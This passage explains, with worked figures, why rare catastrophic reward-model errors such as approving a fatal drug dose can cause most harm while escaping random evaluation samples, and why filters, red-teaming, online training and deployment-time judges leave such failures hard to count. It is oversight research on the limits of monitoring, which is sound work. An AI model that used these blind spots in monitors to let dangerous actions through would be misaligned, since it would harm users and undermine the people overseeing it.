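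Rare errors can still account for most of the harm. Suppose a reward model makes an ordinary mistake, which does 1 unit of harm, on 20% of responses. On one response in 100,000, it approves something that does a million units of harm, such as a fatal drug dose. The ordinary mistakes do an average of 0.2 units of harm per response and the rare ones do 10, or 50 times as much. Yet a sample of 1,250 responses has a 99% chance of containing none of the rare mistakes, which add only 0.001 percentage points to the error rate.

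A developer can look for such errors where they are most likely. Suppose one response in 10,000 is dangerous, and an automatic filter flags 1% of all responses, including 90% of the dangerous ones. Among 1,000 flagged responses, annotators would find about nine dangerous ones, whereas 1,000 random responses would most likely contain none. Because the developer knows what share of responses the filter flags, they can also estimate what share of all responses are both flagged and dangerous. The dangerous responses that the filter misses remain almost impossible to count. Attempts to provoke failures can find some of them, but they don't show how often ordinary use would produce them.

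Continued training on fresh labels doesn't solve the problem either. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that such online training limits only the average regret, so single errors can still occur. In the high-stakes uses the agenda considers, one error could cause large-scale harm. The agenda leaves open whether developers could apply similar methods during deployment to check candidate actions before the system carries them out. Such a check would still depend on a judge that can recognise a dangerous action, and there would be the same shortage of examples for estimating how often that judge fails.
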